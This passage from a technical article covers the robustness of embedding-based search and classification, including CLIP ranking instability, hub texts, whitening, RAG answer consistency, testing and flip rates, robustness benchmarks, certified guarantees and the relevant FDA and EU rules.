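| Wording | Synonyms, paraphrases | Very low |

Most of the models convert text to lower case first, so a query in capitals gave the same ranking as one in lower case. Adding a full stop changed the ranking, even though it didn't change the meaning. Shuffling the keywords harmed the results less than reducing the query to keywords had, which suggests that CLIP is not very sensitive to word order. EVA02-L14 handled paraphrases best but did poorly on queries reduced to keywords.

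Some of the structural edits change what the user asked for. If a query for a man in a red coat becomes "man coat", the search should return different images. Paraphrases are a fairer test because they keep the meaning, and they caused some of the largest changes.

### How much of the ranking changed

Tran and Rossetto summarise the change with a measure based on rank-biased overlap, which compares the first result of each ranking, then the first two, the first three and so on. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the first $k$ results before and after the edit, their measure of instability is

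$$1-(1-p)\sum_{k}p^{k-1}\,\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|},\qquad p=0.99.$$

It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with nothing in common. (The formula printed in the paper divides by $k$ once more. That would give even identical rankings an instability of 0.95, so it is probably a misprint.)

A regression over all models and edits gave a baseline instability of 0.568. At that value, two rankings with the same overlap at every depth would share about 60% of their results. The value mostly reflects long lists, because comparisons of the first ten results or fewer carry less than 10% of the weight. Separate overlap charts also show substantial differences within the first ten results.

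Tran and Rossetto found a strong correlation between how far an edit moved the query and how much the ranking changed, whereas in the experiments on toxicity, diagnosis and X-rays, the distance an embedding moved was a poor guide to whether the decision changed. A likely reason is the number of boundaries. A probe has one, and moving an embedding parallel to it doesn't change the decision. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, each with a boundary where the two documents swap order, so moving the query in almost any direction crosses some of them.

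Tran and Rossetto compared rankings with each other and not with a list of correct images, so replacing one good picture with another counts as instability even if the results are no worse. Edits can also lower the quality of results. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* that minor changes to a query can significantly reduce the performance of widely used text search models.

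### Why trivial edits appear most damaging

Tran and Rossetto also conclude that CLIP overreacts most to trivial edits such as punctuation. They base this on a brittleness index, the logarithm of

$$\frac{\text{instability}\times\text{average distance between queries}}{\text{distance the edit moved the query}},$$

where both distances are cosine distances.

This index would support that conclusion even for an encoder with no special weakness. For a small turn of $\theta$ (in radians), the cosine distance is about $\theta^2/2$, but the gaps between scores change in proportion to $\theta$. A turn of 2 degrees should therefore cause about a tenth as many swaps as one of 20 degrees, but its cosine distance is only a hundredth as large, so its ratio of swaps to distance is about ten times higher. Dividing by the angle instead would remove most of this effect.

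Comparisons between models are more informative, though they have the same problem. The multilingual model had low instability but high brittleness, which may just mean that edits moved its queries very little. EVA02-L14 and FARE2-H14 scored well on both measures, so their advantage is probably real.

### Hubs

Adding a document can also change a ranking, even when the query stays the same. Most new documents affect only the queries they resemble, but a hub, an item whose embedding lies close to very many others, also appears in the results for unrelated queries. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) describes hubs, which researchers have studied since 2010, as a feature of nearest-neighbour search in high dimensions.

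Some items lie nearer than others to the average of all the queries, which makes them slightly more similar to every query. In high dimensions, most items are almost equally far from any given query, so a slight advantage can be enough to make an item a hub, which appears at the top of many lists. If each of $n$ queries returns $k$ results, there are $nk$ places in total, so every extra place a hub takes is one fewer for the other items, and some may never appear in any list.

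*GICDM* (2026) found hubs in the embeddings of all four image encoders and the one audio encoder it tested. In simulated data, hubs became more pronounced as the number of dimensions rose. Naturally occurring hubs can still be fairly harmless. In a test in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), the most frequent natural hub was the top result for 102 of 25,000 queries, or 0.4%.

### One text that matches most images

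A deliberately constructed hub can do far more damage. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) searched for and found, for each of ten CLIP-style models, a text that the model would rate as similar to as many images as possible. The texts are meaningless strings of words and symbols, but the models often rate them as better matches for an image than captions written by people.

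They then used photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection, to search for captions. The table shows how often the top result was correct before and after they added one hub text to the captions. The last column gives the share of images for which the hub text scored higher than a human-written caption.

| Model | Top result correct, before | After adding one hub text | Hub text beat human caption |
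|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.5% | 44.2% | 78.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 57.0% | 52.4% | 67.7% |
| AltCLIP | 57.9% | 50.4% | 52.1% |
| LAION CLIP ViT-g/14 | 64.7% | 59.7% | 58.2% |
| DFN5B-CLIP ViT-H/14-378 | 70.4% | 41.1% | 90.0% |

The hub text displaced 42% of the correct top results for the last model, which was initially the most accurate. Adding an ordinary caption to the CLIP ViT-B/32 test as a control left the figure at 50.5%.

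Accuracy fell less than one might expect from the last column. Each photograph has five correct captions, and the search succeeds if any of them scores higher than the hub text. Searches that already failed without the hub text also can't get worse. The hub text can take only one place in each list, so the share of correct captions among the last model's first five results fell only from 51.0% to 46.4%. A thousand copies of the text did much more harm to longer lists, but an operator can easily remove duplicates.

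Hubs are especially hard to detect when a search compares images with texts, because the system can't check whether the query and result share any words, as it can in a search among texts. Deguchi and colleagues point out that a language model could flag their hub texts as unnatural. This filter might also remove genuine documents full of technical terms, which would be a problem for medical collections.

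### Lowering the scores of hubs

Another defence adjusts the scores. *MINER* (2026), a method for finding images of rare objects, uses a correction called CSLS. If $S_{t,i}$ is the similarity between query $t$ and image $i$, the corrected score is

$$2S_{t,i}-r_t-r_i,$$

where $r_t$ is the query's average similarity to its ten closest images and $r_i$ is the image's average similarity to its ten closest queries. For a given query, $r_t$ is the same for every image, so only $r_i$ affects the order.

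Suppose a hub scores 0.40 for a query and the right image scores 0.38. Suppose also that the hub's average score with its ten closest queries is 0.39, and the right image's average with its own ten is 0.30. Leaving out $r_t$, the corrected scores are $0.80-0.39=0.41$ for the hub and $0.76-0.30=0.46$ for the right image, so the right image now ranks first.

The correction needs a representative set of queries. *MINER* calculates the correction from all the test queries, but a working search engine doesn't know its queries in advance. An operator could use past queries, but the correction might then miss an item that is a hub only for new kinds of query.

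### Crowded embeddings of clinical documents

Mikkelsen tested whether encoders could find a particular clinical document from a short description. The test used three collections of 100 documents each: medical transcriptions, published case reports and notes written by a language model. GPT-4o wrote two queries for each document, one made of keywords and one in ordinary language. Mikkelsen ran the queries through 11 models, two of them in two versions, for a total of 13 configurations.

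The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right document, counted as 0 if the document ranks below tenth. Guessing among 100 documents would score 0.03. Mikkelsen also measured crowding (anisotropy) as the average cosine between pairs of documents. The table shows nine of the configurations. For two of them, Mikkelsen gives only a range for the average cosine.

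| Encoder | Trained for search | Average cosine | Mean reciprocal rank | Change after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | no | 0.974 | 0.523 | +0.160 |
| BioBERT | no | 0.958 | 0.396 | +0.196 |
| ClinicalBERT | no | 0.930 | 0.229 | +0.207 |
| BERT-base | no | 0.926 | 0.250 | +0.200 |
| BGE-base | yes | 0.65–0.92 | 0.872 | −0.046 |
| Nomic | yes | 0.65–0.92 | 0.862 | −0.051 |
| BioLORD | yes | 0.300 | 0.798 | −0.021 |
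| E5-Mistral, average of tokens | yes | 0.751 | 0.663 | +0.066 |
| E5-Mistral, last token | yes | 0.546 | 0.318 | +0.304 |

All four encoders with an average cosine above 0.92 lacked training for search, and all four performed poorly. Medical training did not make up for this. BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text, scored 0.396, and BERT-base scored 0.250. BGE-base, a general encoder with the same architecture as both, scored 0.872. The comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, since the models also differ in their training data.

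The benefit of training for search appears only in the last layers. BGE-base scored 0.400 with vectors from its first layer, 0.106 from its fourth and 0.872 from its last. A developer who took embeddings from the middle layers of such a model would get poor results even if the encoder was good.

The scores depend less on crowding than on whether the differences between document vectors reflect the documents' content. A vector shared by all documents crowds them together but doesn't affect their order. E5-Mistral with the last token had one of the lowest average cosine similarities but scored only 0.318, far below BGE-base.

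E5-Mistral was trained for search, so its low score is suspicious. Its developers recommend using the last token and putting an instruction before the query, but averaging the tokens and leaving out the instruction doubled the score. An error in the recommended set-up could explain this, though the published results aren't enough to tell whether it does.

### What whitening does

Embeddings may vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variation dominate the cosine. Whitening gives every direction the same spread. It subtracts the average document embedding $\mu$, finds the principal components of the documents, divides each coordinate along them by its standard deviation, and rotates the result back. In Mikkelsen's version,

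$$x'=\frac{W(x-\mu)}{\lVert W(x-\mu)\rVert},\qquad W=U(\Lambda+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}U^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the principal components, $\Lambda$ contains the variances along them and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The same transformation then applies to the queries.

Suppose the embeddings of clinical notes vary more in the direction that reflects layout (standard deviation 0.05) than in the direction that reflects diagnosis (0.01). In the table, the right document shares the query's diagnosis but not its layout, and the wrong document shares only the layout.

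| | Layout, diagnosis | Cosine with query | After whitening | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.05, 0.02) | | (1, 2) | |
| Right document | (−0.05, 0.02) | −0.72 | (−1, 2) | 0.60 |
| Wrong document | (0.05, −0.01) | 0.84 | (1, −1) | −0.32 |

Before whitening, layout determines the ranking, and the wrong document comes first. Whitening reverses the order because it keeps the larger variation in layout from outweighing the difference in diagnosis.

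Training for search has a similar but more selective effect. The encoder learns to place a query close to the right document, so embeddings tend to spread widely along directions that help and narrowly along irrelevant ones. Whitening equalizes the spread, which strengthens the directions that training had rightly weakened. This would explain why whitening lowered the mean reciprocal rank of six search-trained configurations by 0.021 to 0.051. The smallest loss, for BioLORD, can't be distinguished from no change because its standard error is 0.017.

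Whitening raised the scores of the other seven configurations by 0.066 to 0.304. Mikkelsen describes these as encoders not trained for search, but the smallest and largest gains both came from E5-Mistral, which was trained for search. The five models without such training gained 0.160 to 0.207. Mikkelsen grouped E5-Mistral with them because whitening helped it, so the rule that whitening helps one group and harms the other is partly true by definition.

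Even after whitening, the best of the seven scored only 0.729. Without whitening, BioLORD scored 0.798, the lowest of the six search-trained configurations. Replacing the encoder is therefore a better remedy than whitening where the operator can do it.

### What 100 documents can't establish

Whitening needs enough documents to measure the spread in every direction. Mikkelsen fitted it to 80 documents at a time and tested it with queries for the other 20. The embeddings have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, but 80 documents vary along at most 79 directions. In all other directions the measured variance is zero, so whitening with $\epsilon=0.00001$ multiplies differences by $1/\sqrt\epsilon\approx316$. In the 79 measured directions, a typical factor would be about 33 for an encoder with an average cosine of 0.93.

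This may have made the test too easy. The 80 fitted documents don't vary in the strongly magnified directions, but the queries and the other 20 documents do. After whitening, a query may therefore be nearly perpendicular to all 80 fitted documents, so the search is mainly among the other 20, which include the right one. Guessing among 20 documents would score 0.15, compared with 0.03 among all 100. The search-trained encoders should have benefited too, so whitening may harm them more than the figures show. Mikkelsen reports that a separate analysis generally found effects in the same direction. That analysis apparently included all 100 documents in the fit, which would avoid this problem.

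Varying $\epsilon$ from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$ also changed some models' scores by up to 0.75 and turned gains into losses for several. Mikkelsen expects $\epsilon$ to matter much less for a hospital with 10,000 to a million documents, because those documents would vary in every direction, but has not tested this.

Finding one document among 100 is also much easier than searching a hospital's records, which contain near-duplicates and copied passages. When Mikkelsen tested five of the configurations on 400 to 500 documents, their scores fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on average, although the better models mostly stayed ahead. With 100 documents, an ordinary keyword search (BM25) scored 0.87, 0.92 and 0.96 on the three collections, and its average of 0.92 was higher than any embedding model's in the study. Queries that clinicians write themselves might share fewer words with the documents, which would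 favour embeddings.

### What a changed ranking does to an answer

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from the top search results. The model usually receives only a few passages, so a small change in the query can replace much of its evidence.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured how rewording a question affects the answers of a system that retrieves passages. A language model reworded each question from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, in several ways. An encoder retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each version, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers. A larger language model then judged whether the answers to different versions gave the same information. Llama also answered every version of a question using the same five passages, to separate the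 effect of the passages from that of the wording.

The overlap in the table is the number of passages that both versions retrieve, divided by the number of distinct passages that either retrieves. An overlap of 0.2 means that the two versions share fewer than two of the five passages each retrieves.

| Average overlap in passages | Share of questions | Answers that agree, own passages | Answers that agree, same passages |
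|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 31% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45% | 54.0% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24% | 64.9% | 69.2% |

Giving the language model the same passages for every rewording of a question raised agreement between its answers by 25.5 percentage points when the rewordings had retrieved mostly different passages, but by only 4.3 when they had retrieved similar ones. Agreement with identical passages (last column) hardly varies, so the questions in the first row were probably not just harder to answer consistently. But about a third of the answers disagreed even with identical passages, so the language model itself is also sensitive to wording.

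Average accuracy changed much less, from 61.0% for the original questions to 58.8% for the reworded ones. Many of these questions have more than one acceptable answer, so two different answers can both be right. As with flips in classification, average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a user would get the same advice after rewording a question.

The harm depends on what the new passages contain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave language models health questions with helpful or misleading documents. Documents written to mislead made the answers much less accurate, though less so when helpful documents were also present. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), five language models answered healthcare questions worse when they received the most contradictory documents instead of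 the most similar ones.

Bad search results have little effect on a system that relies little on them. *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck* (2026) tested a system that writes reports on CT scans using retrieved sentences. Replacing those sentences with random ones, or with findings about the wrong organ, lowered the score for clinical accuracy (F1) only from 0.480 to 0.462. Scores for how closely the wording matched the reference reports stayed the same or rose slightly, so a failed search would not have been noticeable from them.

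## How to test a system that relies on embeddings

Average scores hide many changed answers, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones cancel out. A useful test therefore runs every case twice, with and without a realistic change, and compares the two answers with each other and with the correct one. Recent benchmarks for text encoders also test altered texts. In the broadest of them, English scores fall by 8.4 points on average and the ranking of the models changes. There are also mathematical guarantees, but the ones that take little compute cover changes to the embedding, not to the text or image behind it. Rules in the US and the EU call for this kind of evidence but don't set a limit on how many answers may change.

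### Choosing cases and changes

Tests should use the kinds of changes that the system will meet in use. A hospital that plans to buy a scanner can scan some slides on both its current machine and the new one, and a company that moderates comments can collect the misspellings its users write. The changes in published tests are often more severe than those that occur in practice. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) rotated chest X-rays by random angles of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Classifiers rarely receive X-rays turned on their side, so errors on such images are a poor guide to how often a classifier would fail in a hospital.

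Testers also need to establish the correct answer after each change. If a change should preserve the answer, an expert can check a sample of the altered cases to confirm that it does. The test should also include changes that ought to alter the answer, such as negating a symptom, because otherwise a system that gave the same answer to every input would pass.

Every test should use the same labelled cases, and none of them should be used to train the probe or set its threshold. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, also recommends splitting data by patient, so that images of one person never appear in both the training and test data.

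Small test sets can give false reassurance. If no answer changes in 300 independent cases, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases with no changes.

### Counting changed answers

Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 labelled cases correctly. After a change, 40 correct answers become wrong and 40 wrong answers become correct.

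| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 90% both times, but the flip rate is 8% (95% interval about 6.5% to 9.8%). If the task has more than two labels, some of the 60 cases that stay wrong may also have changed from one wrong label to another, which would raise the flip rate.

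Whether a change did more harm than good depends only on the cases that switched between correct and wrong. If 80 of 1,000 cases switched, 50 to wrong and 30 to correct, accuracy would fall by 2 points. If harm and benefit were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate groups of 1,000 cases would give about 15%, so pairing the results for each case makes the same data much more informative.

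Errors also differ in their consequences. Fazilati and colleagues describe a screening test for a heart disorder that 200 of 1,000 people have. The test finds 160 of them and raises 100 false alarms. If an updated version missed 20 of those 160 patients but removed 20 of the false alarms, accuracy would stay at 86%, while the share of patients found would fall from 80% to 70%. Testers should therefore count flips separately for people with and without the disorder.

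Some labels may flip for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Running the unchanged cases twice measures how often this happens. If 1% of the labels differ between two identical runs, part of an 8% flip rate is noise. A stored probe always gives the same label to the same embedding, but an encoder running on a remote server, or a language model that writes its answers, may give different outputs for the same input.

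Chuah and colleagues did not pair their cases. They altered a random share of the test images, from 20% to 100%, built 200 such test sets for each setting and averaged the error rates. If the error rate is $e_0$ on clean images and $e_1$ on altered ones, the expected error rate with a share $q$ altered is simply

$$(1-q)\,e_0+q\,e_1 .$$

The intermediate shares therefore add no information about the average beyond what the clean and fully altered sets provide. Comparing each image with its own altered copy would also have identified the images whose labels changed. Neither point affects the main finding that classifiers trained with a small share of altered images did about as well on clean images as those trained without any, and better on altered ones.

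### Inspecting the smallest margins

The flip rate counts the embeddings that crossed a boundary but not those that nearly did. The margins reveal those.

Suppose that rewording a text moves its embedding towards or away from a linear probe's boundary by a normally distributed amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. A case with a margin (distance from the boundary) of 0.005 would flip 31% of the time, one with a margin of 0.02 about 2% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.05 practically never. An operator could use these figures to decide which cases a person should review. If a new scanner also shifted every embedding by 0.01 in the same direction, cases with a margin of 0.005 that it moved towards the boundary would flip 69% of the time.

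Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language*, tested a related measure on older text classifiers. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the predicted probabilities change as the embedding moves. For logistic regression with predicted probability $p$, it equals

$$p(1-p)\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

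This is largest at $p=0.5$, on the decision boundary, and falls steadily on both sides, so for a linear probe it ranks cases exactly as the margin does.

Datta and colleagues replaced 10% to 20% of the words in each text with words that have similar vectors. About 85% of these attempts changed the label for reviews that scored highest on the measure, compared with about 10% for those that scored lowest. But across a random sample of reviews, the correlation between the measure and the share of successful attempts was only 0.30 to 0.38. Small margins can help testers find fragile cases, but they don't show for certain which labels will change.

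A large margin can also mean that a classifier is missing changes in meaning. In one example of a robust text, the classifier wrongly kept labelling a glowing review of a television show as positive after "love" was changed to "hate" and "excellent" to "terrible".

Distances between embeddings predict failure even less directly. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) trained three encoders to sort prompts into four classes, and each classified about 99% of them correctly. One class contained ordinary prompts and another contained prompts disguised with look-alike or invisible characters. In the encoder whose distances they report, the closest ordinary and disguised prompts were only 1.02 apart, while two ordinary prompts were 1.71 apart on average. They conclude that accuracy hides fragility. But the result also shows that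 classes can be close together with few errors. A small gap is therefore a reason to test the cases near it, but it doesn't show that they fail.

### Repeating the test after every update

After an update, the operator should run the old and new systems on the same labelled cases and compare the answers one by one. The test should cover every component that affects the result, such as the probe, its threshold, any map between old and new embeddings, and the search index.

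It helps to set the limits before seeing the results. An operator might reject any update that turns more than 10 correct answers in 1,000 into wrong ones, even if it corrects 50 others. Margins are harder to compare between encoders, because a new encoder may place its embeddings closer together, which shrinks every margin without making the system less reliable. It is fairer to divide each margin by how far ordinary rewordings or rescans move embeddings in the same encoder.

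The operator needs correct labels for a random sample of recent cases, because a fixed test set can't show that users have begun to write differently or that a clinic now sees different patients. If a system is 90% accurate, 200 such cases will contain about 20 errors, give or take four. A fall to 80% would double the errors and be easy to notice, but a fall to 88% would add only four, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence can't replace the labels, because a probe can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

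### Benchmarks that alter the text

Developers usually compare text encoders on fixed collections such as the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). An encoder may score well there partly because it was trained on the same or similar texts. SAGE, PTEB and HTEB alter the texts before scoring the encoders.

| Benchmark | How it alters texts | Models | Fall in scores | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
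| SAGE | Fixed rules, such as deleting characters | 5 encoders, 4 word- or character-based measures | Best model keeps 0.457 of its search score | Best encoder at clustering is the least robust |
| PTEB | Rewording by a language model | 5 in English, 4 multilingual | 2.7 points in English, 1.2 multilingual | Average order unchanged |
| HTEB | Eight kinds of rewriting by a language model | 11 in English, 9 multilingual, 4 of them in both | 8.4 points in English, about 2 multilingual | Many models change places |

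*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested encoders from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Voyage. For its robustness score, a program makes superficial changes to a document, such as deleting every tenth character or replacing some letters with digits. It also makes changes meant to alter the meaning, such as shuffling the words or sentences. Ideally, the encoder places the original document closest to the superficially altered copies, further from its summary and furthest from the shuffled copies. The encoders scored between 0.011 and 0.319 out of 1.

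These scores are unclear because the paper defines them in two ways. In the main text, a score is the share of documents for which the whole order is right. In the appendix, it is the average success rate of three separate comparisons. Many of the results are close to one third, which fits the appendix better, because a model would score exactly one third if one comparison always succeeded and the other two always failed. It is also debatable whether a document with shuffled sentences should be further away than a summary. The shuffled document is still about the same topic, and a search engine should probably still find it.

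SAGE's search test alters documents in 18 ways and measures the fraction of the original score (nDCG@10) that remains after each change. The best encoder averaged 0.457, but this is a harmonic mean, which weights the worst results heavily. An encoder that kept 95% of its score under 17 changes and 5% under the other would average only 0.475. Some changes may also be extreme, since they draw on a test that removes up to 90% of a document. The figure therefore doesn't mean that ordinary typing errors halve search quality.

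In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) had the language model Gemma 3 27B reword the texts during the test, and repeated this six times with new rewordings. Because the texts are new each time, developers can't tune an encoder to them in advance. Scores on the English tasks fell by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. Classification scores fell most, including a drop of 5.8 points on a task that sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. Frank and Afli suspect that classifiers rely on keywords that the rewording removes.

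Larger encoders weren't more stable. On tests of sentence similarity, the Qwen3 encoders with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters lost 4.2, 5.5 and 5.0 points. The models' ranking by average score stayed the same, but their ranking on some tasks changed. In recognising tweets with the same meaning, for example, the best encoder fell to third place.

Part of the loss may come from rewordings that changed the meaning. People rated sampled rewordings in eight languages other than English 4.05 out of 5 on average for similarity to the original, but gave 13% of the Hausa pairs a score of 0. Only language models checked the English rewordings.

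A second benchmark by the same researchers, *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026), added changes of style and length as well as translation, and tested 16 encoders on 32 collections. Translation accounts for much of the larger English loss, and without it the average fall shrinks from 8.4 to 4.6 points. Operators whose encoders receive only English texts can ignore the translation part of the score.

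Kendall's $\tau$ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the share of model pairs that change order is $(1-\tau)/2$. Between the rankings on the original and altered texts, the average $\tau$ was 0.555 for the English collections and 0.761 for the multilingual ones, so about 22% and 12% of the pairs changed order. In the overall English ranking, NV-Embed-v2 fell from first to fourth. Rankings differed less between repeated runs than between original and altered texts, so the random choice of rewordings doesn't explain most of the change.

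HTEB also checked its texts better, by having people rate 800 altered English texts. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5 for quality, which includes preserving the meaning. The embeddings changed substantially even for texts that these people considered faithful. For a small practical test, Frank and Afli recommend rewording the texts and either expanding or summarising them, and adding translation only if users write in several languages.

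PTEB and HTEB report changes in average scores, not flip rates. If classification accuracy falls by 5.8 points, at least 5.8% of the labels have changed, but the true share may be much higher.

### The same brain scan in a different order

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (August 2026) reports a paired test that shows how far accuracy and stability can diverge. For each of 90 patients, models chose between glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, metastasis from a cancer elsewhere, and "unsure". The models generate their answers as text, so the results don't measure how far any embedding moved. The table shows how often the answer changed on T2 images, which are scans in which fluid looks bright.

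| Change | GPT-5.4 | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Slices in reverse order | 14.4% | 48.9% |
| Slices shuffled | 11.1% | 57.8% |
| Diagnoses named in the opposite order in the question | 11.1% | 67.8% |

MedGemma, which has medical training, was far less stable than GPT-5.4, a general model. When the question named the diagnoses in the opposite order, MedGemma changed about two thirds of its answers, roughly as many as would change if it picked one of the three answers at random each time. With only 90 patients, the figures are imprecise. The 95% intervals for the share of answers that changed when the slices were reversed are 7.8% to 22.2% for GPT-5.4 and 37.8% to 58.9% for MedGemma.

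When the slices were in reverse order, GPT-5.4 changed 13 answers, 10 from wrong to correct and 3 from correct to wrong. This split is approximate because the study has no category for a change from "unsure" to a wrong diagnosis. By that count, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.0%, so a test that measured only accuracy would have shown an improvement. In about 20% of T2 cases, reversing the slices also changed which side of the brain GPT-5.4 said the tumour was on, although each image was unchanged.

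The study set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, but it reports no flip rate for identical inputs, so some of GPT-5.4's flips could be random. Chance is unlikely to explain MedGemma's much higher flip rates, because they varied widely with the type of change.

### What a guarantee covers

A test covers only the changes someone tried, whereas a guarantee covers every change up to a certain size. For a linear probe, the margin is an exact guarantee of this kind. In a search, the first result stays first as long as the change is smaller than the smallest margin between it and any other document.

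These guarantees concern steps in the embedding. To extend them to inputs, one must know how strongly the encoder responds. If an input change of length $r$ can never move the embedding by more than $Lr$, a margin $m$ protects every input within a distance of

$$\frac{m}{L}.$$

For deep encoders, the provable bound on $L$, the most an encoder can amplify an input change, is usually too large to be useful. If each of twelve layers could at most double a change, the bound would be $2^{12}=4{,}096$, and a margin of 0.05 would guarantee the same result only for input changes smaller than 0.000012. The encoder may amplify changes far less than this, but that is difficult to prove.

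Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as a pixel's brightness can, but an operator can define a finite list of edits and try them all. If ten words in a text have four synonyms each, there are 40 possible single replacements. If replacements can be combined, each word has five options, including the original, which makes $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, versions of the text.

Randomised smoothing provides guarantees without a value for $L$. It adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if this label has probability $p>0.5$, the outcome of the vote cannot change within a radius of

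$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$. For $\sigma=0.05$ and $p=0.95$, the radius is $0.05\times1.645\approx0.08$.

The proof uses the worst case, a flat boundary. At a distance $m$ from this boundary, noise leaves the label unchanged with probability $p=\Phi(m/\sigma)$. Solving for $m$ gives the formula, $m=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Smoothing a linear probe's embeddings therefore only recovers the margin, which the operator can calculate exactly with one division. Smoothing is useful for classifiers with curved boundaries, or when the noise is added to the input and the whole encoder is treated as part of the classifier.

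Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the method uses a lower bound estimated from the noisy copies. The table gives the largest radius the method can certify with 99.9% confidence, which it reaches when every copy gets the same label.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on $p$ | Radius for σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.19 |

Testing takes longer when noise is added to the input rather than the embedding, because the encoder must process every noisy copy. At 5 milliseconds each, 100,000 copies take more than eight minutes for a single case. If the noise is added to the embedding instead, the encoder runs once and only the small classifier runs 100,000 times, which takes seconds.

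Input noise also makes encoders less reliable if they weren't trained on it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided retraining by placing an existing noise-removing model in front of an existing image classifier. For 71% of the images tested from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the label was correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the image of length up to 0.5.

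That length is small for an image. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each number changes by about a third of a grey level. The weakest attack that Gabriel and Yusuf tried on chest X-rays had a length of about 8, or 1.8 if they applied it after normalising the images. Both are well outside the guarantee. A guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so a wrong label can have as strong a guarantee as a correct one.

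### What regulators require

In the US, a manufacturer that changes an authorised medical device may need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer may make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

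The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. A plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a diagnostic tool with a frozen encoder, the protocol could specify the labelled test set, the limits on newly wrong answers, and the steps to take if an update exceeds those limits. The guidance is not legally binding and does not set an acceptable flip rate.

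Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will be binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act puts AI in many medical devices in that class, but usually not ordinary search engines or comment filters. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. Providers must also make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and guard where appropriate against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't define robustness numerically or prescribe a test.

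These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
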